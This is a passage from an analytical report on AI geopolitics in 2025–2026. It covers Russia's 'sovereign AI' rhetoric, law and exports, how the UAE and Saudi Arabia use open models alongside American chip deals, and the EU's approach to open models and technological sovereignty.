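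The English wording comes from the Associated Press (AP) and RT, a Russian state-funded broadcaster. The official English transcript, the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), includes only Putin's opening remarks, which do not mention AI. He admitted in those remarks that some countries had larger populations and more advanced technology, and said Russia needed new advances to keep its sovereignty. So Putin was speaking for a country that was behind, and his promise to share applied only if Russia took the lead.

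The nuclear comparison also implies less sharing than it seems to. Russia's civilian nuclear exports are mostly power plants that customers pay for, and have little in common with the weapons assistance Kroenig studied. The Russian state company Rosatom builds, owns and operates the Akkuyu plant in Turkey, for example. A similar AI export would be closer to a service run by the supplier than to published model weights.

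Putin's later speeches were more about foreign technology inside Russia. AP reported that at a Moscow conference in November 2023 he called the "monopolistic dominance" of foreign AI in Russia unacceptable and objected to Western ethics in models trained on Western data. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* quotes him calling a year later for Russia's own "sovereign artificial intelligence". In November 2025 he ruled out "critical dependence on foreign systems", according to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*. *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reported that he also wanted a task force to coordinate work on Russian models. A government can end foreign dominance of its own market by favouring domestic products, without sharing technology with other countries.

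The Foreign Ministry still makes the wider argument that AI should serve all countries and not a narrow circle of states and corporations. Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov made it on 9 July 2026, during the UN's new dialogue on AI governance. *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that he wanted the discussion to stay in the UN because it guarantees sovereign equality and non-interference in states' internal affairs. Non-interference gives the Russian government an answer to foreign criticism of how it censors AI.

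Putin returned to the subject of dependence on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, the annual conference of Sber, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's AI development. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports his warning that Russia must not reach a point where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. Washington had cut off foreign users of Fable 5 five months earlier, but Putin gave a different example. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, he recalled that foreign partners had "simply left" and put Russian businesses in a difficult position, presumably referring to the companies that withdrew after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He considered it just as dangerous for outsiders to use software covertly for their own purposes.

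Putin sounded more relaxed at an investment forum on 1 December, where he said that even large corporations can hardly keep the results of AI development to themselves. The news site Life.ru quotes him as saying that they spend the money "and then it spreads all over the world". He put global investment in AI at $2.75 trillion for 2026. At AI Journey he had also warned that the most advanced models were becoming more expensive, that their commercial success was not guaranteed, and that banks lending to such projects were taking a risk.

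Together, these remarks make a case for letting others pay to develop frontier AI and then using what they produce. But if AI spreads as easily as Putin says, nobody can hold a monopoly for long and there is less to oppose. His November and December arguments are consistent only if the technology spreads in a form that Russia can run itself. A foreign provider can switch off its API even if it serves every country, but it can't switch off published weights, the strongest of which come from China.

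### What Russia has to share

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Russian companies exhibited what their industry association called a full national AI "stack". The Russian AI Alliance's *More Than Just a Prototype* (2026) lists Sber's flagship model GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, language models from Yandex and T-Bank, software agents and a humanoid robot. It describes GigaChat 3.5 as 40% more compact than its predecessor and four times faster at writing long texts, but doesn't compare it with any foreign model. YandexGPT 5 Lite is the only language model it calls open-source.

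In November 2025, Sber also released the weights of a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra, a model with 702 billion weights, under the permissive MIT licence. Sber trained the model itself but followed the architecture of DeepSeek-V3. YandexGPT 5 Lite has only 8 billion weights, so it takes little computing power to run but is much less capable than the large Chinese models. Yandex started training the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and T-Bank built T-Pro 2.0 on Qwen 3.

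Using another developer's model design creates less dependence than building on its weights. Sber can keep using DeepSeek's published architecture to train new models whatever happens in China. A developer that starts from Qwen saves most of the cost of training, but needs Alibaba to publish the next version if it wants to keep up. China's draft export controls could delay that release.

Evidence on the quality of Russian models is thin and comes partly from their makers. RT's *Putin announces international AI alliance* (2026) repeats a Yandex source's claim that the company's Alice AI LLM Flash beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on 56% of business tasks. Even if true, this is a narrow win over the small version of a model that OpenAI has since surpassed several times. Kiselev's *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) calls GigaChat and similar projects niche products for the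 domestic market, particularly the state sector.

A free model of this quality can't do much to lower American companies' prices. In the earlier example, a customer values the leader's answer at 10 and the free Chinese model's at 8, and running either model costs 1. Suppose Sber publishes a free model that also costs 1 to run, and the customer values its answer at 6. The customer would gain 5 from using it, compared with 7 from the Chinese model, so they would ignore it and the leader could still charge 3. Sber's model would lower that price only for tasks where it beats every other free model. Work in Russian is the most plausible case, but it is a small part of what OpenAI or Google sells.

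Russia also lacks chips. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI chips were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war. The actual drop was smaller because the figure omits some shipments through third countries. Jamestown's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a Russian company that advertises a "sovereign" server design whose AI chips all come from the grey market.

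In May 2026 Sber said it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat. Chinese developers are short of those chips themselves, so Sber would have to compete for them with Alibaba and Moonshot. By Epoch AI's estimates, all countries other than the United States and China together have only about 18% of the world's AI compute, and Russia's share of that is unknown. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* describes the general trend.

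Putin emphasises Russia's energy. In May he told a forum in Astana, Kazakhstan, that Russia's nuclear, hydroelectric and fossil power could supply large data centres, and in November he ordered the development of large and small nuclear plants for AI. Cheap electricity would be a useful contribution to a partnership with a country that has chips, but it does little for Russia alone while its data centres lack processors.

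Russia has skilled people, but many of them have left. Kiselev's example is Nebius, a company that the founder of Yandex set up in the Netherlands. In 2025 it agreed to supply Microsoft with billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Kiselev argues that a company based in Russia could not have made that deal because of sanctions and because no global corporation wants Russian state agencies to have access to its clients' data. The risk of such access also gives foreign governments a reason to hesitate when considering a Russian AI service.

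### The 2026 AI law

On 26 July 2026 Putin signed Russia's first federal AI law, which took effect on 1 September. It applies to models with at least one billion parameters and creates two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national". According to the Atlantic Council, stricter rules on which models qualify will take effect in March 2027.

| | "Sovereign" model | "National" model |
|---|---|---|
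| Origin | A Russian developer controls it throughout its life and can fully reproduce it | May include foreign components under open licences, if the Russian developer controls them |
| Answers and data | Generated and stored in Russian-owned data centres in Russia | The same |
| Government check | Compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | The same |

The second category allows the use of Chinese technology. A Russian company that trains Qwen further on its own computers could probably have the result recognised as national, even though Alibaba did most of the work. This is a practical concession to the shortage of chips, and Russia's official definition of AI independence therefore permits considerable reliance on foreign technology.

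The AI law continues an older policy of protecting the domestic market. According to The Russia Program, Russia created a register of domestic software in 2015 and generally barred government bodies from buying a foreign product when the register contained a suitable Russian one. The AI law also promises state support for Russian developers. Sber and Yandex can gain from talk of foreign monopoly without exporting anything, if it helps them win government customers at home.

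The check on values lets officials influence a model before anyone uses it. The law has no list of forbidden questions, but a developer that wants recognition must persuade the state that its model respects existing limits on speech, including speech about the war in Ukraine. The Atlantic Council expects some developers to go further than the law requires, to be safe. In April a deputy minister from the ministry that drafted the law said AI should block certain user questions and filter the answers.

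Russian models already avoid sensitive subjects. The Atlantic Council cites a 2025 study that found many outright refusals from GigaChat and YandexGPT. *Sovereign Intelligence*, by the Ukrainian advocacy group Ukraine Crisis Media Center, reports that both models evade questions about the status of Crimea and the killings in Bucha. It adds that this angers Russian nationalists, who want the models to state that the occupied regions belong to Russia. Refusals withhold information from foreign users but are unlikely to persuade them of Moscow's view, so these models are better suited to censorship than to propaganda.

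### Is state control the real export?

One of the law's stated aims is to promote Russian models abroad. The Atlantic Council argues that Russia's real offer is control, since its models are behind and it depends on foreign parts. A government that buys a Russian system could have it suppress opposition content, describe protests as security threats or flag officials who ask sensitive questions. Moscow could also gain influence through updates, technical support and access to data under Russian law.

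The law doesn't specify whether a foreign government that buys a model gets a copy to run and modify on its own computers, or only access to a service in Russia. Recognised models must generate their answers in Russia, which suggests a service unless exported versions are exempt. In that case, the customer would send its citizens' questions to Russian data centres, and Moscow could switch the service off. Putin said in November that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of people, and by that reasoning Russia's customers should worry about the values in Russian models.

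The Atlantic Council is making a forecast, and it names no country that has bought such a system. It probably also overestimates how much authoritarian governments need Russia. Such a government can download a Chinese model, train it to avoid chosen subjects and run it on its own servers. Russia would have to offer something more, such as experienced engineers, integration with police or ministry databases, or a low price for the complete installation.

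### Sber's exports and the BRICS alliance

According to the Atlantic Council, Sber's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters in June 2026 that Sber's main target markets were African, Asian, Latin American and Pacific countries that want their own AI but cannot afford to develop it. He conceded that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but said they would be affordable and easier to adapt to local needs.

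Vedyakhin compares Sber's offer with the cost of building a model from scratch, which few countries would attempt. A more realistic alternative is to adapt a published model, as the Ugandan developer of Sunflower did with Qwen and then Gemma. Sber's offer is cheaper than adapting a model only if the buyer would otherwise have to pay a lot for engineers and computers.

By November, Vedyakhin was describing exports to BRICS countries as promising. The BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Vedyakhin Assesses Prospects for Exporting Russian AI Solutions to BRICS Countries* summarises his remarks at AI Journey, where he cited growing demand and cooperation between governments. The summary mentions no contract, customer or revenue. In Shanghai he had been more specific about one joint product, the integration of Yandex's assistant Alisa into Chinese-brand cars. That is useful business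 for Yandex, but it gives no foreign government an AI of its own.

Even before the war, Russian AI companies sold little abroad and depended on imports, according to a 2021 study for the Russian government cited in *Russia at the Forefront of Front-Line AI* (Buksha, 2025). Sanctions have since made exporting harder, but they have also given Russian companies more reason to look for customers in BRICS countries.

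Common standards in BRICS could make it easier to sell a Russian product in several member countries. Vedyakhin wants such standards, and he names a shared collection of examples of how members use AI as a priority for the AI Alliance Network. Putin announced an alliance of BRICS countries for AI development, the Russian magazine Profile reported, and told the Astana forum that Russia had helped to establish an AI alliance of scientists, universities and businesses from several countries. He also proposed a high-level meeting in Russia in 2027 on sovereign models and on connecting computing and energy infrastructure.

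Sharing examples takes little effort, and common standards will take years to negotiate. Neither gives members a model or computing power. Xi has also offered BRICS a cooperation centre and an open-source community, and Chinese companies can back these offers with better models than Russia's. Russia may therefore have a visible role in the alliance while members get their technology from China.

Russia may want to receive technology through BRICS as much as to supply it. Sputnik's *Russia Suggests Strengthening BRICS Cooperation in AI, Digital Transformation* (2026) reports that at an August meeting of BRICS finance officials in Jaipur, India, the Russian delegation asked for "equal access" to the latest technologies and a chance for every member to create its own products. It also proposed independent payment and reinsurance systems, because sanctions and asset freezes were limiting members'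 growth. China has the most advanced AI of any member, so Russia would gain more from equal access than it would give up.

### Influence, markets or cover?

A company's motives are harder to separate from the government's in Russia than in China. Russia's Finance Ministry owns half of Sberbank, according to Gateway House, an Indian think tank. In 2024 the bank's head, German Gref, accompanied Putin around a GigaChat exhibit before Putin spoke, according to the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024). When Vedyakhin promotes technological sovereignty, he may be doing diplomacy for the government as well as selling software.

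Russia has gained little market access from its rhetoric so far. Nine years after Putin promised to share Russian know-how, Sber's managers still talk about prospects. Sales could follow, especially to governments that already buy Russian weapons or reactors and trust Moscow more than Washington. But those governments can use Chinese models without Russia's help, and Russia can't match China's supply of models or chips.

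Russia may have gained some influence by opposing AI monopoly, although most of that influence goes to China. Many developing countries share Russia's objection to a few states and companies controlling AI. Russia was also a founding signatory of WAICO, and the easier technology-export terms promised to members could matter a good deal because Russia is short of data-centre equipment. But Russia's long partnership with China explains its place in WAICO at least as well as its speeches about monopoly do.

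The clearest benefit is a justification, at home and abroad, for state control. If foreign AI is a threat to sovereignty, the government can present censorship, preferences for state-controlled companies and compulsory local data centres as self-defence. But the policy has not fully persuaded Russian officials. Jamestown reports that in December 2025 the technology entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov told a presidential council that officials were using Western language models for their daily work because the models were better. He warned that officials would inevitably leak state secrets through them.

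Russia's promise to share would be more credible if Sber sold a foreign ministry a copy of GigaChat to run, modify and keep on its own servers. The ministry would gain independence from the American companies and from Moscow. The weights Sber published in 2025 already allow this for an older model. Sber would have to decide how much control to give up over its newer systems and the support contracts that come with them.

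## Do the Gulf states share technology or trade alignment for access?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia publish AI models but depend on American companies for advanced chips. The UAE's main AI company gave up its Chinese hardware partners to get American investment and chips, while Saudi Arabia has so far obtained chips without breaking with Huawei. The two countries' published models probably did little to improve their terms of access, because the strongest ones appeared after the main agreements and run on American chips.

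### Falcon, K2 and ALLaM

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, began publishing its Falcon models in 2023. Falcon-180B was one of the largest open-weight models of its time. Its licence required companies to get permission before selling access to it as a hosted service. Moonshot put a similar condition in Kimi K3's licence nearly three years later.

The institute has since turned to small models for local languages. In October 2026 it released Falcon-Emirati, which has 7 billion weights and specialises in the Emirati dialect, according to the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad (2026). An older model, Falcon H1, came first in a ranking of national AI models by the research firm Counterpoint. The ranking assesses ownership, how the developer built the model, command of the local language and real-world use, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops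 new global sovereign AI index*. A model can do well on all four criteria and still be far behind the frontier.

The K2 models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe building a reasoning model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. They chose Qwen because Alibaba had not yet trained it to reason step by step, which let them test whether their own training method worked. They then ran the model on hardware from the American company Cerebras.

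Three months later the university published K2-V2, which has 70 billion weights and doesn't build on Qwen. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the model outperforms Qwen2.5-72B and comes close to the larger Qwen3-235B. The team trained it on about 12 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a twentieth of the compute threshold in China's draft export controls. The team still relied on a small model from the French company Mistral to generate some of the training data, about 950 billion words of questions and answers.

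In September 2026 MBZUAI released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion weights, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. MBZUAI (2026) announced that the release included the training data and code, which few developers of large models publish. However, the model card for the largest version, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, says that the data and training code "will be released". (IFM is the university's Institute of Foundation Models.)

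The card also compares K2 Horizon with GLM-5.2, which China's Z.ai published in June. GLM-5.2 scores higher on 14 of the 17 tests with results for both. But GLM-5.2 has twice as many weights, and K2 Horizon can run on a single server with eight Nvidia chips, so a university with little hardware might still prefer K2 Horizon. Customers who can run GLM-5.2 already have a better free model for most tasks, so K2 Horizon puts little extra pressure on American prices.

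Saudi Arabia's main model is ALLaM, an Arabic-language model whose largest current version has 34 billion weights, according to TahawulTech. The state-backed company HUMAIN offers it through a public app, HUMAIN Chat. Saudi developers also published a preview with 7 billion weights under the Apache 2.0 license in 2025. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told AB magazine that the company's technology was "built in Saudi Arabia by Saudi talent". But Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the CNAS index, lists ALLaM among the models built on Meta's Llama. Since Meta has stopped publishing its newest models, HUMAIN may need a different base for later versions.

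Publishing weights doesn't set the Gulf states apart from other states behind the frontier. Of the 50 national language-model projects that Consensus Drift counted, 43 had released their weights in some form or announced that they would. The Gulf releases alone are therefore weak evidence of a strategy towards Washington.

### What the Gulf states bought from America

In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the UAE's main AI company, and took a seat on its board. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an analysis of the region's AI strategies, reports that G42 had to give up its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology companies. In return it gained access to advanced Nvidia chips and OpenAI's models.

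A much larger agreement followed in May 2025. According to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's rule on chip exports the day he landed in Riyadh. He then unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for a five-gigawatt AI campus, led by G42 with American partners. The U.S. Department of Commerce calls it the largest such deployment outside the United States (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, prevent the diversion of American technology, and invest in data centres in the United States.

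Construction has been slower than the announcements suggested. The first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips, presumably the first under the new agreement, arrived on 8 May 2026, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Compute as Statecraft* (2026). Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported on 8 December that two buildings were complete. They will provide the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the campus's planned capacity. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site was only then starting commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before regular use.

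Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership with Washington in November 2025, and that month the Commerce Department approved chip exports to both Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN and the UAE's G42. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, INSS (2026), puts the initial quantity at tens of thousands of chips for each country and says both plan to acquire hundreds of thousands. The Saudi approval came with security and reporting requirements. Huawei has kept its role in Saudi Arabia's 5G network, although Washington has objected to it since 2019.

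By September 2026 HUMAIN was planning more than six gigawatts of capacity and seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). That would pay for only a small part of the plan, since one gigawatt of AI data centres costs tens of billions of dollars. The UAE's announced totals also need caution. CNAS finds that the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed worldwide, but its figures combine stated intentions with money already spent.

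Much of what the two countries are buying will remain partly under foreign control. Abu Dhabi's $3.5 billion government cloud, for example, keeps official data inside the emirate, but the American company Oracle operates it with Nvidia chips. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* also notes that American authorities can use the US CLOUD Act to demand records of users' queries from American operators, even when the servers are abroad. Those records can reveal which emergencies a ministry is preparing for.

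### Offers to Africa and India

At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the UAE promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa, about 240 times the grant for the University of Cape Town's shared servers. The pledge came with a budget, unlike the training places and regional centres that Xi Jinping promised in 2026. But it is small compared with the UAE's commercial plans, which include $35 billion to $59 billion for data centres in France.

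The value of the pledge will depend on how much help the UAE delivers and in what form. An African university would control servers bought with a grant, whereas a subsidised subscription to a service in Abu Dhabi would mainly benefit the UAE by gaining it a customer.

The UAE's project with India is closer to a sale than to aid. Shaping Tomorrow reports that G42 and the Indian government formalised commercial terms on 15 May 2026 for a cluster of 64 Cerebras computers. C-DAC, an Indian state research centre, will operate the cluster under rules that India sets. This gives India more control than buying answers through an API, but an American company supplies the computers, so India still depends on American export policy to replace them or add more.

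G42 also wants to sell AI services from its own data centres. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, linked this plan to the Abu Dhabi campus, according to EconoTimes' October 2026 report *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. If the plan succeeds, foreign customers will depend on the UAE as well as on the United States, which controls the supply of chips. The Middle East Institute considers Gulf alignment valuable to American companies because it expands the computing capacity that uses their technology. These exports would therefore strengthen the American position more than challenge it.

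### Did an alternative to America improve the terms?

A buyer can get better terms if the seller believes the buyer has alternatives. Falcon and K2 gave the Gulf states some independence from OpenAI's services, but what the states mainly needed from Washington was permission to import chips. A model can't replace chips, and a country that trains its own models needs more chips.

China was the more plausible alternative. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China remains a viable supplier for Saudi Arabia and the UAE because it offers strong open models and doesn't tightly regulate chip exports. But Huawei produces only a small fraction of Nvidia's output, and Chinese developers need Huawei's chips too. The UAE could therefore hardly have threatened to fill a five-gigawatt campus with them, though it could more credibly have threatened to let Chinese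 companies build smaller data centres and run its networks.

| Date | Event | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | G42 gives up Chinese partners | The UAE traded alignment for access, and its Chinese ties were worth something as a concession |
| May 2025 | Washington drops the chip rule and backs the Abu Dhabi campus | Terms improved, but Trump rescinded the rule for all countries |
| September 2025 | MBZUAI releases K2-Think, built on Qwen | The UAE kept some Chinese technology, but this came too late to affect the May agreement |
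| November 2025 | Washington approves chips for HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia could keep Huawei and still buy American |
| December 2025 | MBZUAI publishes K2-V2 | The UAE did not need to keep building on Qwen |
| 2026 | Work on the Abu Dhabi campus continues despite war with Iran | The UAE remained committed to the American partnership |

G42's break with its Chinese partners supports both readings. The company accepted American conditions, but it had something to offer only because it had worked with Huawei. Having given up those partnerships, it can't offer the same concession again when it wants more chips.

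MBZUAI's use of Qwen for K2-Think looks more like a convenient test case than a message to Washington, although the model's release only four months after the campus agreement makes it look like a hedge. Preparing and training a model the size of K2-V2 takes months, so MBZUAI was probably already working on its own base model when it released K2-Think. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* finds no evident contractual barrier to using Qwen, so the American conditions seem to have targeted hardware and business partnerships more than published weights. Washington approved more chips two months after K2-Think's release, but nothing suggests that the model persuaded it to do so.

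Saudi Arabia is better evidence for the value of an outside option. It kept Huawei in its network and still got American chips, although its best-known language model builds on an American one. But its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, has also allocated about $40 billion to AI, and *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* suggests that the size of the Saudi relationship may make it politically harder for Washington to impose conditions. It is unclear from the approval alone whether Washington was worried about China or attracted by Saudi money.

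The two Gulf states also weaken their position by competing with each other. They could negotiate jointly for chips, as they have coordinated on oil, but they are building separate infrastructure. American suppliers can therefore turn to one if the other asks for too much.

### Partners with doubts

Gulf governments also hoped that an AI partnership would give Washington a reason to protect them. Semafor quoted Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations calling AI "the mother of all insurance policies" but noted, before the war with Iran, that the idea was untested. Iran began retaliatory strikes in February 2026. Gulf air defences intercepted thousands of attacks on the UAE alone, but Iran said it had targeted cloud-computing facilities because they supported military operations.

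CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* argues that the UAE had aligned itself most openly with the United States and Israel, and that Iran attacked the UAE's more cautious neighbours less fiercely. It reports that advisers in the region were asking whether alignment had made their countries safer or turned them into targets. Amazon's cloud infrastructure had hosted Gulf banking and civil services while processing targeting data for the American military, and Gulf governments had little say in this.

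These doubts did not stop construction. State-backed companies in the UAE protected their workers at the height of the war and kept building the campus, according to Al-Eqtisadiah, and HUMAIN said its plans were on schedule. This supports the view that the Gulf states are partners in the American position, though they may have stayed partly because they had already spent so much and had no other supplier on the same scale. Depending on one supplier also brings commercial risks. In November, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) warned that turmoil at Nvidia could complicate the region's plans. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) argued that the same turmoil and uncertain American policy might give Gulf technology companies an edge.

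K2 is part of the UAE's branding. MBZUAI said in its announcement that K2 Horizon "cements the UAE's leadership", and the university's president, Eric Xing, praises the UAE as a country that chose to build AI rather than wait for it. Such publicity can attract researchers, and the university's institute also has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris. The release doesn't look like an attack on American companies, since Amazon's cloud and Cerebras are among the partners that sell access to the model.

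The models have practical uses as well as advertising value. Researchers can learn from the published training data and methods, and small developers can adapt the models without Abu Dhabi's permission. K2 also gives the UAE a fallback if Washington cuts off access to American models, as it did in June 2026. Ministries could keep running K2 Horizon on the chips they already have, although they would lose the abilities that only the stronger American models offer.

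## Does the European Union use openness against American firms?

The European Union (EU) supports open models mainly because it wants a fallback of its own. Its AI law gives developers who publish their models' weights only a small concession, and the EU spends little on open models. When Washington cut off foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for cooperation. Other EU policies, such as competition law and preferences in public purchasing, could take revenue from American firms, but they don't require Europe to give any technology away.

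### The AI Act's exemption for open models

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence, with details of the model's architecture and use, needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

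This exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Their developers must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Kimi K3 probably exceeds this limit, although it may fall well short of the one in China's draft export controls, which is ten times as high. K3's licence would be another obstacle to the exemption, because the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission.

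The exemption therefore helps smaller models most, and these take little revenue from American frontier developers. It doesn't favour European developers either, since Google can use it for Gemma. It saves a developer only some paperwork, which is little reason to give away a model that was expensive to train.

### Public money and computing power

OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres, has been building open models for all the EU's official languages since February 2025. Its budget is €37.4 million, a little over half of it from the EU. Mistral, the leading French AI developer, raised 80 times as much in a single funding round in 2026. OpenEuroLLM's budget may be enough for a useful model in Maltese or Estonian, but not for one that competes with OpenAI's best. Europe also divides its public money among many developers. Open Future's *Beyond Open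 Source* lists several other publicly supported projects, including EuroLLM and the national projects SOOFI in Germany and PLLuM in Poland.

Switzerland, which is not an EU member, has published more of the process behind a model. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion weights. They also published its training code, intermediate versions and the methods for reconstructing its training data. Other researchers can therefore examine the training process and, with enough compute, try to repeat it. Training took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, below the AI Act's limit.

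The EU plans to spend far more on computing power. InvestAI, announced in February 2025, aims to mobilise €200 billion, partly for "gigafactories". Each of these data centres would have the computing power of at least 75,000 advanced AI chips, according to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). In June 2026 the Commission was still about to invite bids to build them. It wants the gigafactories to run on open-source software, but it also promises users that their "proprietary models" will remain under European oversight, so a developer could train a closed model there and sell access to it.

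### The 2026 sovereignty package

The Commission published that document on 3 June 2026 as part of a package on technological sovereignty, nine days before the withdrawal, so the package can't have been a response to it. The Commission set investment targets of €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres, €100 billion for cloud and AI projects including the gigafactories, and €2 billion for open source. Open source would get less than 0.5% of the total. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that these are mostly sums the EU hopes to attract from public and private investors.

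The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would make governments assess how much protection from foreign control each of their cloud services needs. It would also encourage them to buy open-source software and to count a bidder's contribution to European industry in its favour. American companies could lose some public contracts as a result. But *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only around 10% of cloud contracts would require a strong European sovereignty standard, and that any supplier could compete for the rest. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European suppliers, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

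If the EU mainly wanted to weaken American firms, it could do so more directly through competition law than through open weights. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors and customers. In December 2025 the Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta's terms for other companies' AI assistants on WhatsApp. Such cases can win a European developer access to customers even if it publishes nothing, but they can't give it a better model.

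### Mistral's models and owners

Mistral publishes many, but not all, of its models. It sold its first large model, Mistral Large, only as a service in 2024 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day. In December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The European Open Source AI Index found the weights online but no training code or information about the training data. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*, some of the company's models have permissive licences, some have restrictions on commercial use, and others are available only as commercial services.

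A small organisation could run some of the published models. Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026 under a modified MIT licence, needs only four AI chips, according to LabIndex's *Mistral Medium 3.5*. In October, Mistral presented a larger model, ML4, and said it would be the strongest open-weight model outside China, according to Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026).

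The qualification "outside China" is important because better Chinese models limit Mistral's effect on American prices. In the earlier example, a free Chinese model worth 8 to a customer limits the American leader's price to 3. If Mistral's free model is worth 7 and also costs 1 to run, a customer who is willing to use the Chinese model will ignore Mistral's, and the leader can still charge 3. For a customer who refuses Chinese models and has no other alternative, Mistral lowers the leader's highest price from 10 to 4. Mistral therefore puts the most pressure on American prices among customers that are likely to refuse Chinese models, such as defence ministries. Even for these customers, it has to compete with open-weight models from Google and Nvidia.

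American companies also own part of Mistral. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, the EU risks being colonized*, reports that Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, so the new shares make up at most about 14% of the company. South Korea's Samsung led the round. The other investors included Nvidia, the American investment firm a16z and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Commission promotes as an answer to Europe's shortage of risk capital. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, had become Mistral's leading shareholder a year earlier.

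Nvidia owns shares in Mistral and also supplies its chips. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to the company's *Mistral 3*. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a little over three months. One gigafactory would have at least 25 times as many chips, and they would be faster if its builders bought newer ones. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to expand its data centres.

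Mistral now markets independence along with its models. In August it announced that customers could have their requests processed within their own region, which Mistral AI (2026) presented as part of what Europe needs "to control its AI future". In an October essay called "Build or surrender", its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that nobody owns the protocols that run the internet, whereas an AI model has an owner who can raise its price, restrict its use or withdraw it. The June withdrawal supports his argument, but Mensch would also benefit if governments accepted his conclusion that Europe must build its own frontier models.

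Shortly before the essay, a Mistral customer replaced Mistral's models with Qwen, GLM and Kimi running on European servers and halved its costs, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. The customer thus got much of the protection that Mistral sells without paying Mistral for it. Mensch's argument is stronger for future models, which Chinese companies or their government may decide not to release.

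### The response to the withdrawal

European governments protested at losing access to the American models. Two days after the order, a Commission spokesperson said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, said the next day that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk. According to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026), she wanted to cooperate with partners on powerful models, but also to act faster to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

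Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026) reported that the two countries used a technology fair in Paris that week to call for European sovereignty. The French government announced €655 million for AI, which Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) calls ridiculously small compared with American spending. The announcement came so soon after the order that officials must have planned most of it beforehand.

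Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Data centres alone would not solve the problem of US access restrictions, because Anthropic would still have to obey American orders. The French AI and Digital Council makes the same point about American services hosted in France in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), though it thinks hosting might help France negotiate.

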